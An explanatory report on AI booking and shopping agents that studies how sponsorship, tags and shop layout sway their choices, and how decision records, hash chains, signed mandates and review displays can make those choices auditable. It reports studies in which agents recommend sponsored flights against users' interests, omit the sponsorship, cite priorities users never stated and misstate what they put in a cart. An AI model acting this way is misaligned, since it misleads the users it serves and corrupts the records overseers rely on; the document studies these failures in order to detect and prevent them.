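P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

Here c₁ is the sponsored fare, c₀ is the cheaper fare, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. A high β means the model avoids the expensive flight when the extra cost is large for this user, and a high γ means it recommends the sponsored flight more often when the site earns more. On a comparable scale, β was 2.57 for Gemini 3 Pro and γ was 0.01. Most other models also responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent. Some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more.

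Even when the user had enough money only for the cheaper ticket, models recommended the sponsored one in 21.4% of trials on average.

### What the agents told the user

The first experiment measured only choices. In the second, the user had already chosen a flight on an airline that wasn't a sponsor and asked the agent to book it. Wu and colleagues measured how often the agent brought up the more expensive sponsored flight and, when it did, how often it failed to say that the flight was sponsored.

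| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first experiment) | Brought it up unasked (second experiment) | Left out the sponsorship, among replies that brought it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% |

The last two columns are averages of the paper's detailed results for richer and poorer users, with and without reasoning where both were tested. Some differ from the paper's summary figures. The abstract's 94% for GPT-5.1 comes from a single condition. In the text, Claude brings up the sponsored flight for 28% of poorer users and 50% of richer users, which is lower than any of the detailed results.

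Claude left out the sponsorship in 98% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, not in 98% of all replies. Multiplying the two rates within each condition gives the share of all users who were told about the flight but not the sponsorship. In the detailed results, this share was about 73% for Claude, 78% for GPT-5.1 and 37% for Grok.

Of these five models, Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often but was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. Grok showed the reverse pattern. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent that rarely recommends sponsored options will also disclose sponsorship.

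Across all the models tested, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship. Leaving out the price was less common, at 21%, and happened mostly with weaker models. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so checking those facts would not have told a user why the agent had mentioned a second flight. Some agents also praised the sponsored flight. When Grok mentioned that flight, it nearly always described it more favourably than the one the user had asked for, while Claude almost never did.

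### Does the result hold for other models?

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models that the first study hadn't tested, plus OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. All ten open models recommended it more often to wealthier users, but the gap was statistically significant for only three individually.

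The finding that most models favour the sponsor more than half the time did not hold, as only three of the twelve models did so. Maier and colleagues also report a close match for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an α of 0.81 in their formula against 0.86 in the original. But they seem to have compared two different scales, because their 0.81 corresponds to a probability of about 69%, while the original 0.86 appears to be a probability itself.

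These rates also depend on which language model classifies the replies. For the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o classified 47% as sponsored recommendations and GPT-4o mini classified 71%. The gap was wider for undisclosed sponsorship, which GPT-4o found in 33% of the replies and the open model gpt-oss-120b found in 5%. Wu and colleagues also used a language model as judge, so their 65% is a rough figure.

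In the replication, the judge was at first mistakenly shown each model's hidden reasoning along with its answer, and it found undisclosed sponsorship in only 3% of cases. The models had copied the site's list of sponsors into their reasoning, and the judge counted this as telling the user. When the judge saw only the answer, the rate for the open models was 72% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. A company could make the same mistake by searching its agent's full output for the word "sponsor" and concluding that the agent disclosed almost everything. The saved reasoning could still help someone investigate a booking later, because it may contain the only mention of the sponsor.

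Maier and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

A counterfactual test can miss the influence of sponsorship if it changes only the size of the commission. A tester who cut the commission from 20% to 1% would see almost no change. But when the user told the same model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors, its rate fell from 61% to zero, so the instruction had far more effect than the size of the payment. To test whether the commission led an agent to choose C, a tester has to remove the sponsorship altogether.

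### Asking for a comparison table

The instruction to disregard sponsors was one of four short requests that Maier and colleagues added to the user's message. The table gives the share of trials in which the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
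| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request worked best and takes no technical skill to write. The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked almost as well without a table. The experiment doesn't show how much the table contributed.

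The wording also replaces the user's preferences with a simpler rule. In the flight example, "the cheapest acceptable one" would select A at €150, although the user might pay €40 more to avoid changing planes. This traveller would do better to ask the agent to list every flight with its price, stops and landing time, and then apply the preferences already given. Nobody tested that version in these experiments, so it might protect less well against a sponsor. But the user would at least see A and B next to C, which would make an odd recommendation easier to notice.

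### Were the agents just following instructions?

The models favoured the site's sponsors as the site had asked, which could be seen as a reason to dismiss these results. A human sales assistant with the same instructions might do the same, and most people would blame the employer.

Wu and colleagues reply that the prompt encouraged the models to recommend sponsors but left the decision to them. If the models were simply obeying, their rates should not have varied so much with the model and the user's wealth. In another of their experiments, people short of money asked for advice and the prompt named two payday lenders as sponsors. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of replies, while every other model did so in at least 60%. Claude's result shows that a model can take harm to the user into account and decline to promote a sponsor.

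Obedience also fails to explain a result from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini. When the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, these models often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials. (The instruction did help with many other models, and in the replication it lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.)

The objection is somewhat persuasive for the recommendations, especially under the prompt that included an instruction to guide customers towards sponsors. It is much less so for the missing disclosures, because none of the prompts included an instruction to hide anything. A model might treat a site's instructions as confidential, but it could still disclose that an airline is a sponsor without quoting them. A user who wants to know why the agent suggested a flight lacks the same information whether the model or the site is to blame.

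### Position, tags and endorsements

The way a shop presents its products can also sway an agent, even when nobody instructs it to favour anything. Four studies tested this, mostly with ordinary goods. Their main results are about which products agents chose, so they can show which cues influence an agent but give little evidence on whether it discloses them.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, assigned tags at random, and varied prices and ratings. Because chance decided which product received a tag, differences in how often agents bought tagged products show the effect of the tag itself. The researchers estimated these effects with an additive score much like the one for the flights:

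P(product j) = exp(Uⱼ)/(exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈))

A product's score, U, is the sum of the contributions of its price, rating, position and tags. The higher the score, the more likely the agent is to buy the product.

Suppose an agent would normally buy a product 10% of the time. These are the rates after the shop adds a tag.

| Tag | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
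| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The "Sponsored" tag in the mock shop made agents slightly less likely to buy, whereas the models in the flight experiments often favoured sponsors. The results probably differ because the shop showed sponsorship as a label on a product, while in the flight experiments the information came with a request from the site. A commission that appears as a tag in the fare data might count against flight C, but the same commission could help C if the site asks the agent to favour partners who pay it. An execution log that saves only the fare data would not include that request.

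A sponsored tag makes agents less likely to choose a product, but sponsors can still benefit because they usually pay for a better position as well. All three models preferred the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column in that row, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of those two positions made Claude about five times as likely to buy it.

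Telling the agents to ignore position didn't substantially reduce its effect. The preference for early positions also remained when the agents received a plain list of data instead of a web page, so agents that query airline systems directly may have it too. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top. The researchers asked the agents to explain each purchase, but the main results cover only what the agents bought.

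*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Each agent compared two products on a shopping site, and one sometimes carried a line such as "This product is a best seller!" When both products had the same price and rating, such lines made 14 of the 17 models significantly more likely to choose that product, by roughly 10 to 62 percentage points.

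Thirty people made the same kind of choice between products whose prices and ratings hadn't been equalised. The added lines shifted their choices by 9.9 points on average. In that condition, the lines shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 37.2 points, but several models, including GPT-5 Mini and o3, reacted about as much as people or less, so agents are not always easier to sway. Most models were far more sensitive to ratings than people were. A higher rating raised the chance of a purchase by more than 30 points in 14 models, compared with 5 points for people.

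These percentages come from the agents' choices. The agents also wrote down their thinking before each action, and Cherep and colleagues analysed that text separately.

A stated preference could remove most of a cue's influence. When the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, lines citing experts lost nearly all their effect. When it said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed them almost every time and paid little attention to price or ratings. A traveller could use this by telling the agent to disregard badges, but an agent that reacts so strongly to stated preferences may also give too much weight to a mild preference for nonstop flights.

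### What is a cue worth in money?

How often an agent chooses a tagged product can understate how strong the tag is. Two tags that each get a product chosen every time at equal prices look equally strong, even if one would stop working after a €2 price rise and the other only after a €20 rise.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solve this by raising the price. They show an agent two comparable products at the same price and add a cue to one. Then they make that product more expensive in steps until the agent chooses it only half the time. The extra cost at that point is the cue's price-equivalent. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent still picks the product at a premium of g, then

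price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2

The researchers also swap the order of the products and which one carries the cue, because agents tend to pick whatever comes first.

The line "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" affected GPT-4o's choices as much as a 12.9% price difference, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. "Only a few left in stock" had the effect of a 1.6% price difference, although GPT-4o chose the product with that line 95% of the time when prices were equal.

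The same conversion works for the commission on flight C. Suppose two flights each cost €150 and are identical except that only one has the commission tag. The tag's hidden bonus was 0.40 points, and each euro is worth 0.005 points, so the agent would keep choosing the tagged flight until its fare reached €230. The tag has a price-equivalent of €80, or 53% of the €150 fare. The agent gives the commission more weight than a nonstop flight, which is worth €70.

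A high price-equivalent can also mean that price has little effect on the agent's choices. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing some products with a cue at more than double the price. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time when their prices differed by 10%. A tester should therefore first check how the agent responds to price without any cue.

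Buecheler and colleagues required one-word answers, so they measured choices but not explanations. They tested only headphones and coffee machines, and the percentages varied with the product and task wording. It would take a test on flights to show whether the 12.9% applies to an airline's "best seller" badge.

### When the whole shop steers

Real shops use many cues at once. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces, including one for short-term lodging, and gave agents tasks with exactly one best product. They tested the same products and user requests in a neutral version of the shop and in a version that used eight common sales methods, such as sponsored placement, countdowns and fees that appear late. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral trials and 17.3% of trials with the sales methods.

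The strongest model in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. On the general-retail tasks, the same model scored 51.7% in the steering shop, and a higher reasoning setting raised this to 90.0%. Newer and larger models also generally did better. But in a shop with 2,112 products, the model at the higher setting bought the best product in 90.0% of neutral trials and in none of the 50 trials with sales methods. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results.

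These figures cover purchases, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol discloses sponsored placement more often than the older models in the flight experiments. GPT-6 Astra is newer still, and these results may not apply to it.

Sponsored placement affected which products the agents bought as well as which they saw. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. After the move, they opened it in all 60 trials and bought it in 48.

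Li and colleagues also read the agents' rationales and found that some cited priorities the user had never stated. In one test, the user wanted a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, without saying which mattered more. The agents mostly bought the best laptop they had seen for the feature mentioned first, then explained that the user wanted to prioritise that feature. An agent asked to book "a nonstop, cheap flight" might similarly choose B and explain that the user cares most about flying direct.

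## How can an agent be built so that its record matches its decision?

In the CAVEAT test shops, agents bought a laptop and then explained the purchase by citing a priority the user had never stated. A developer can largely prevent this by having ordinary software pick the flight with a fixed formula, while the language model still reads the request and writes the reply. The reasons in the decision record then come directly from the calculation that picked the flight.

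### Separating the choice from the wording

First, the model turns the user's request into a form. For the flight, the form has two hard constraints: landing by 18:00 and a fare of at most €250. It also has two preferences valued in euros: €70 for a nonstop flight and €30 for the familiar airline. Each line includes its source, and the user can change any line before the search begins.

Euro amounts suit this stage better than weights, because the software doesn't yet know the range of fares. Once the offers arrive, it subtracts the value of each advantage from the fare:

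adjusted price = fare − €70 (if nonstop) − €30 (if on the familiar airline)

This gives €150 for A, €90 for B and €160 for C, so B wins by €60 over A. That equals B's 0.30-point lead in the additive score.

Next, code that involves no language model removes the flights that break a constraint, scores the rest, selects the best and immediately saves the decision record. The purchasing tool accepts only orders that include the number of a saved record, so the agent can't buy first and fill in the reasons later. The language model then turns the computed reasons in the record into a sentence for the user. Finally, a checker compares that sentence with the record and rejects any reason that isn't in the record.

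Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proposes a similar division for healthcare billing and the disclosure of security flaws. The agents can only propose actions. A separate rule-checking component, which has access to the state of the whole system, accepts or declines each proposal. It logs exactly one entry per decision, and the entry for a declined proposal includes the rule the action would have broken.

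Sterling illustrates the need for this with a budget of $100,000 and two agents, one of which may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000, and an agent that sees only its own task can't detect the overrun. The same could happen on a trip if one agent books the flight and another books the hotel from a shared budget. A single component that approves or declines each proposal in turn would decline the second purchase.

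Sterling proves mathematically that such a system never breaks its rules and records every decision faithfully. But the proof takes the rules as given, and the software enforces a badly specified rule as strictly as a good one. If the model enters 08:00 on the form instead of 18:00, the code will exclude all four flights and correctly log the reason for each. Sterling also expects real software to have bugs and recommends a further layer of monitoring.

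### The complete record

For the flight example, the whole decision record fits in a short table.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "Arrive by 18:00, at most €250, no change of planes if possible, price matters most" |
| Offers received | A: €150, one stop, lands 16:30. B: €190, nonstop, lands 15:10. C: €230, nonstop, lands 13:00. D: €120, nonstop, lands 20:30 |
| Exclusions | D, which lands at 20:30 when the limit is 18:00 |
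| Preferences and sources | Low price and nonstop, from the request. Familiar airline, inferred from 8 of the last 10 bookings |
| Weights | Price 0.50 over the range €150 to €250, nonstop 0.35 (€70), airline 0.15 (€30). All are the model's estimates, which the user left unchanged |
| Scores | B 0.80, A 0.50, C 0.45 |
| Choice and runner-up | B, with A as runner-up |
| Result without booking history | B 0.65, A 0.50, so still B |
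| Commissions | C pays the booking site. None reported for A, B and D. The formula has no term for commissions |
| Software | Name, version and settings of the language model, and version of the scoring code |
| Time | Form confirmed 10:01, offers received 10:02, choice saved 10:03 |

Anyone with this record can repeat the calculation by hand. The software saves the record before the agent pays, so the payment appears only in the execution log.

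The record includes a line for commission, even though the formula ignores it, so that the user can see whether the chosen flight earned the site money. "None reported" is accurate for flights with no commission in the fare data, since the site could still earn one.

### Checking the model's sentence

Suppose the model drafts "I chose B because it is nonstop and on your usual airline, and you like to have the afternoon free." If each reason must cite a line of the record, the checker accepts the first two and rejects the third, because no line mentions a free afternoon. Figures are easier to check, because code can recalculate that B costs €40 more than A.

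The checker should also reject a reason that is in the record but did not change the choice. The record includes the airline preference, but B wins without it, so "I chose B because of your usual airline" is false. Ordinary code can catch this using the saved result without booking history.

The explanation "B is nonstop" would pass every check so far, although it omits that a cheaper flight was available. To prevent such omissions, the developer can add a rule that each explanation must include the chosen flight's main disadvantage compared with the runner-up.

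Free wording makes the record harder to check. A person or a second language model has to decide whether "convenient for your day" refers to the landing time, and the model can be wrong too. Fixed sentence templates avoid this problem but read stiffly.

### What this guarantees

If the code works as intended, the design guarantees that the terms in the record are the ones that ranked the flights. A commission can't add hidden points, because the formula has no term for it. The guarantee doesn't cover the steps before scoring.

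The model may misread the request. If it turns "no change of planes if possible" into a requirement, the code drops A, and the record accurately gives that requirement as the reason, even though the user stated only a preference. The user's best chance to catch this mistake is on the form.

The agent may also search selectively. If the model chooses to query only one travel site, its record of the four offers there can be completely accurate but miss a better fare on the airline's own page. A developer can reduce this risk by having code query the same list of sources every time and log any that fail.

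A cue can also influence the values on the form, and whether anyone would notice depends on which flight benefits. B dominates C on the user's three preferences, so no positive weights on them can make C win. To make C win, the model would have to add a preference, such as early arrival. If the value of an arrival rises from 0 at 18:00 to 1 at 13:00, and the other weights shrink in proportion, early arrival needs about 45% of the total weight before C beats B, and a reader would notice a preference with that much weight and no source.

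If A paid the commission instead, the influence would be much harder to see. The model could raise the price weight to 0.75, which selects A and still fits the user's request, so nothing in the record would look wrong.

The developer can therefore have the model set the values before it sees any offers, and a checker can confirm the order from the times in the record. This is not enough if the site has already given the model standing instructions to favour partners, as in the sponsored-flight experiments. In that case, the developer can have a separate call to the model fill in the form, using only the user's request and history. The user still needs to be able to change the form after seeing the flights, since people often discover what they want by looking at the options. The software then saves who made each change and when, and recalculates the scores.

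### Letting the model choose and replaying the choice

The alternative is to let the model read the offers and choose freely, save everything it received, and audit the choice by replay. A replay runs the saved input through the same model again, either as it was or with one detail changed as a counterfactual test.

Replay requires more data than the table above contains, including the full text the model read and every reply from its tools. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) shows how software can collect much of this automatically. A wrapper around each call to a language model saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and parameters such as the temperature (a setting that controls how much the output varies).

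A tester can use the saved search results in place of live fares only while the model makes the same requests as before. If the model requests a new search, the log contains no result for it, and the tester has to stop that run or invent a result.

The number of runs also grows quickly. If the offers contain ten cues and a tester removes them one at a time, running the original and each altered version 100 times takes 1,100 runs for one booking. Those runs show only how often removing each cue changes the choice. With the formula, one recalculation shows exactly how removing a cue affects the choice.

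Providers also withdraw or update models, and an update can change what an agent picks, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the ACES test shop. A replay after such an update tests a different model from the one that made the original choice. Replay is therefore better suited to regular checks on an agent's general behaviour than to explaining a traveller's past booking.

Free choice has an advantage, because a model can consider things that nobody has turned into a number. Suppose the user asks for a charming hotel. The model could rate charm from 0 to 10 and pass the rating to the formula. If the user would pay €12 for each point, a €150 hotel rated 9 beats a €120 hotel rated 6, because the three extra points are worth €36 and the price difference is only €30. If the model rated the first hotel 8 on another run, the two extra points would be worth €24 and the cheaper hotel would win. The arithmetic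 is exact both times, but the result depends on a rating that nobody can verify.

The same goes for a lively neighbourhood or a restaurant with the right atmosphere for an anniversary. Such qualities also tend to depend on how features combine. Old furniture may be charming in a country house and depressing in an airport hotel, so adding separate scores for the furniture and the building would misjudge their combined effect.

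A workable compromise is for code to apply the price and location limits and the model to present the few remaining hotels, with the photographs and review passages each description is based on. The user makes the final choice. If the agent has to choose alone, the record should label the charm rating as the model's opinion.

The model can also give its opinion in a form that is easier to test. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that do scientific research, points out that when a choice is embedded in generated text, a tester has to identify the alternatives and the standard for a good answer before judging the choice. The paper's small model receives a fixed list of options and gives each one a probability, and software keeps every option that is plausible enough. In tests, the resulting sets averaged 1.5 options and included the right answer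 97.1% of the time.

Those right answers came from rules the researchers had written, and the model had trained on cases built with the same rules, so the accuracy wouldn't carry over to matters of taste. The format could still help with hotels. If an agent rated two hotels about equally plausible, it could show both, and the record would list what it had compared. The probabilities would not explain why the model rated a hotel as charming.

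### Tracing a reason to its source

A provenance graph stores the connections between the items in an audit trail, such as prompts, fares and scores. PROV, a general format for such graphs from the web standards body W3C, has three basic kinds of item: data, activities that use or produce data, and the people or software responsible. Souza and colleagues extended PROV with types for AI agents, their tools and each call to a model.

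In the flight example, a graph would connect the ticket to the choice of B, the choice to the scoring, the scoring to the offers and the form, and the form to the call in which the model read the user's request. A checker could also follow the links forward. If the fare for A turned out to be wrong, the checker could find every result that had used it.

Souza and colleagues tried this on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The agent uses scores from a physics simulation to choose how to print each layer. Each decision affects the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

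A link in the graph shows that a step received some data, but not whether the data affected the outcome. If a language model chose C freely, the landing time and the commission tag would both connect to that choice, and a checker couldn't tell from the graph which one mattered. When code makes the choice, the checker can tell from the formula.

In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue that making an agent's actions visible doesn't make them auditable, because a long log may contain the evidence for a claim without showing where it is. Their tool starts from the claims a reviewer wants to check and connects each one to the actions, files and checks behind it, with labels such as "supports", "produces" and "checked by". In one example, an agent recommends a house to fit the user's preferences, and a reviewer can trace which files the agent read and how its intermediate results support one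 another.

Fixed code copies the lowest layer of LEDGER's graph from the session log, so that layer is direct evidence. A language model then groups the entries and links them, and Kim and colleagues describe the resulting structure as an interpretation. A "supports" link can therefore be wrong, like any other statement by a model. The scoring design avoids this problem because each reason comes from a known line in the record, so ordinary code can connect "B is nonstop" to B's fare data.

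### Making changes to the record detectable

The company that stores an audit trail may have a motive to alter it, for instance after a complaint about a commission. An append-only log, such as Sterling's ledger, offers some protection because the software can add entries but not change or delete them, so corrections are added as new entries. But the people who run the database can often bypass the software, so anyone checking the log also needs a way to detect changes.

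A hash function provides one. It computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any text. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, use this for agents that negotiate over insurance and business purchases:

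hᵢ = H(cᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here c is an entry's content, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. A chain for the flight could begin with these two entries, whose hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B chosen, A runner-up, C pays a commission | none | 7f3a |
| 2 | User approved B at €190 | 7f3a | c21e |

Suppose someone later deletes "C pays a commission" from the first entry. Its hash becomes, say, 90bd, but the second entry still contains 7f3a, and the mismatch exposes the change. They could also replace 7f3a with 90bd in the second entry. That would change the second entry's own hash, c21e, but only someone who had kept a copy of c21e elsewhere would notice.

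Someone outside the company therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash. Roy and Singh periodically publish a hash on a public blockchain. For a single booking, emailing the hash c21e to the user with the ticket would be enough.

Roy and Singh also arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines them in pairs until a single hash covers everything. Proving that one entry belongs to a set of a million takes only about 20 hashes. A company can therefore prove that a user's record is unaltered without revealing anyone else's bookings.

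None of this tests whether an entry was true when the software saved it. Each of Roy and Singh's entries includes the agent's reasoning. If the agent wrote "nonstop and lands earliest" when it had chosen the flight because of the commission, the chain would preserve the false reason. The chain also can't reveal an offer that the software never logged.

### Signed purchase instructions

Payment companies have developed a similar safeguard for the purchase itself. It uses digital signatures, which someone creates with a secret key and others can verify without that key.

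Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy specific items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

If the user is present, the seller first signs the final offer, such as B for €190. The agent prepares the mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user the purchase and gets their approval. No language model may run this screen. The Checkout Mandate contains a hash of the seller's signed offer, so if the seller later raised the fare to €210, the new offer wouldn't match the approval. The seller has to verify the mandate in ordinary code, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

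According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, if the user will be away, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The user confirms this and signs a set of conditions. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the purchase with its own key, and the seller and payment companies check the purchase against the conditions. A seller who is unsure what the user wants can require the user to return and confirm.

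The €250 limit is easy to express, since AP2 has a standard condition for a range of amounts. A landing time would probably need a new type of condition, which developers can add if they also specify how software should evaluate it.

A, B and C would all meet both limits. C costs €230 and lands at 13:00, so an agent that picked it for the commission could still produce valid mandates. The protocol doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. In a dispute, AP2 treats the mandates as evidence of what the user and the companies involved "saw", not of why the agent chose the flight.

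Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification compatible with AP2, uses up to three signed layers. In the first, the card provider confirms the user's identity and links it to a key on the user's device for about a year. In the second, the user signs either the final purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. The third layer is used only when the user has set limits and left. The agent then signs the payment and the purchase it has chosen, and these signatures expire after about five minutes.

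Software enforces the limits on amount, payee and merchant, but descriptive fields such as brand, colour and size only provide context. If the user's wish for a nonstop flight went into a descriptive field, a payment for a flight with a stop could still go through.

In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), promises "a clear audit trail" for resolving disputes, covering who authorised the agent, what the instructions were and what the agent and the seller did. The draft specification itself leaves dispute resolution out of scope. According to an individual proposal on the website of the IETF, an internet standards body, the existing conditions in Verifiable Intent cover what someone is buying, who is buying it, for how much and with which payment credential.

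With these protections, the agent in the live booking that The Paypers described would have needed new approval from the cardholder for any further purchase. A developer could also save a hash of the decision record with the signed approval, so that nobody could replace the record later. But a signature proves only that someone approved a purchase and that the text has not changed since, not that the reasons in the text are true.

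### Who may read the record, and for how long?

A good decision record is also valuable to sellers. The record for choosing B shows that this user values a nonstop flight at €70 and the familiar airline at €30, so with A at €150, the agent would still choose B at any fare below €250. An airline that read the record would learn that it could have charged almost €60 more.

Alavi and Nozari (2026) found in *When Agents Shop for You* that removing the numbers may not be enough. In an experiment on shopping for headphones, they gave a buying agent either a description of a shopper, such as a consultant who travels frequently, or a confidential budget in dollars. Each description was meant to fit a shopper willing to pay one of six amounts between $50 and $500. The agent then talked to a seller's agent for up to four turns, and another language model estimated how much the shopper would pay from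 the transcript alone.

When the agent had only a description, the estimates rose almost exactly in step with the intended amount (slope 1.00), but they rose much less when it had a confidential budget (slope 0.21). The average error was $48 with descriptions and $92 with budgets. After the researchers removed the shopper's occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts, the slope was still 0.93, because the agent's questions and hesitations also revealed how much the shopper could spend. For example, an agent that deliberates over a $40 difference is probably shopping for someone with little money.

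The researchers invented both the shoppers and the amounts, so the estimating model may have shared their assumptions about what a consultant spends, and real consultants vary more. The experiment also tested conversations with a seller, not stored records. But a decision record contains the preferences, the rejected offers and often the exact trade-offs, so it could easily reveal more than a short conversation.

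For this reason, only the user should have the full record by default. The airline needs the offer, the approval and the receipt, but not the weights or the runner-up. Both payment protocols limit what each company sees, since the agent discloses only the parts of a signed instruction that the recipient has to check. An independent reviewer investigating a complaint about a commission would need the scores and exclusions, but usually not the user's booking history. Access control has to be designed separately, because the wrong people can still read a tamper-evident log. Sterling explicitly leaves the log's confidentiality out of scope.

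Alavi and Nozari doubt that instructing an agent to keep preferences private is enough, because the agent reveals them through how it shops. They suggest changing the system instead, for example by placing an anonymising intermediary between the shopper and the seller, though this would somewhat reduce personalisation. Scoring in code may also help. If the software asks every airline for all flights on a route and date, then ranks them on the user's side, the query reveals little about what the user would pay.

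How long to keep the record depends on its purpose. AP2 doesn't cover retention, and neither do the time limits in Verifiable Intent, which determine how long a signature can authorise a purchase. The user may need the full record until the trip is over and the period for refunds and complaints has passed. After that, the rejected offers, weights and booking history are mostly a privacy risk, while the approval and receipt may still be needed for accounts or legal duties. Keeping the full prompts for a replay is pointless once the provider has withdrawn the model.

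A developer can keep the log append-only and still allow personal content to be deleted by storing that content separately and putting only its hash in the chain. When the software deletes the content, the hash remains and the rest of the chain can still be verified. The software should add a random string to the content before computing the hash. Otherwise, someone could hash every likely entry, such as each round price limit from €50 to €500, and find the one that matches.

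## What should the user be shown, and when?

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't help a traveller who never reads it. If the agent has treated "no change of planes if possible" as a requirement, the record will show the mistake, but the user still has to notice it before paying. The display should therefore make mistakes easier to catch. Researchers have tested whether displays do this more with web searches and shopping tasks than with flights, and people missed many errors even when the displays were carefully designed.

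### Long lists of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Together, participant and agent got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10, and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

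The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which also affects the price. An agent could make the same kind of mistake with a baggage fee.

The list of steps could also be wrong. One participant ordered extra food and read that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained two.

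Participants found the steps wordy and repetitive. Many concentrated on the final answer, and some looked further only if it seemed unlikely. An estimated price usually looks normal, so users who check only unlikely answers wouldn't notice it.

### Showing requirements and assumptions

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, then what the agent had assumed. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct.

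| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to easier questions.

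People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This may explain the flowchart's poor result, because an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly, for example by misreading one of the fares it planned to compare. A participant who favoured the specification liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two displays suggested unjustified confidence. But some participants felt lost without the process, and they went back to the original steps more often with the specification than with the other displays.

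The third study therefore linked the specification to the original steps. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the original for the rest. They were right 73% of the time with the original display and 77% with the new one.

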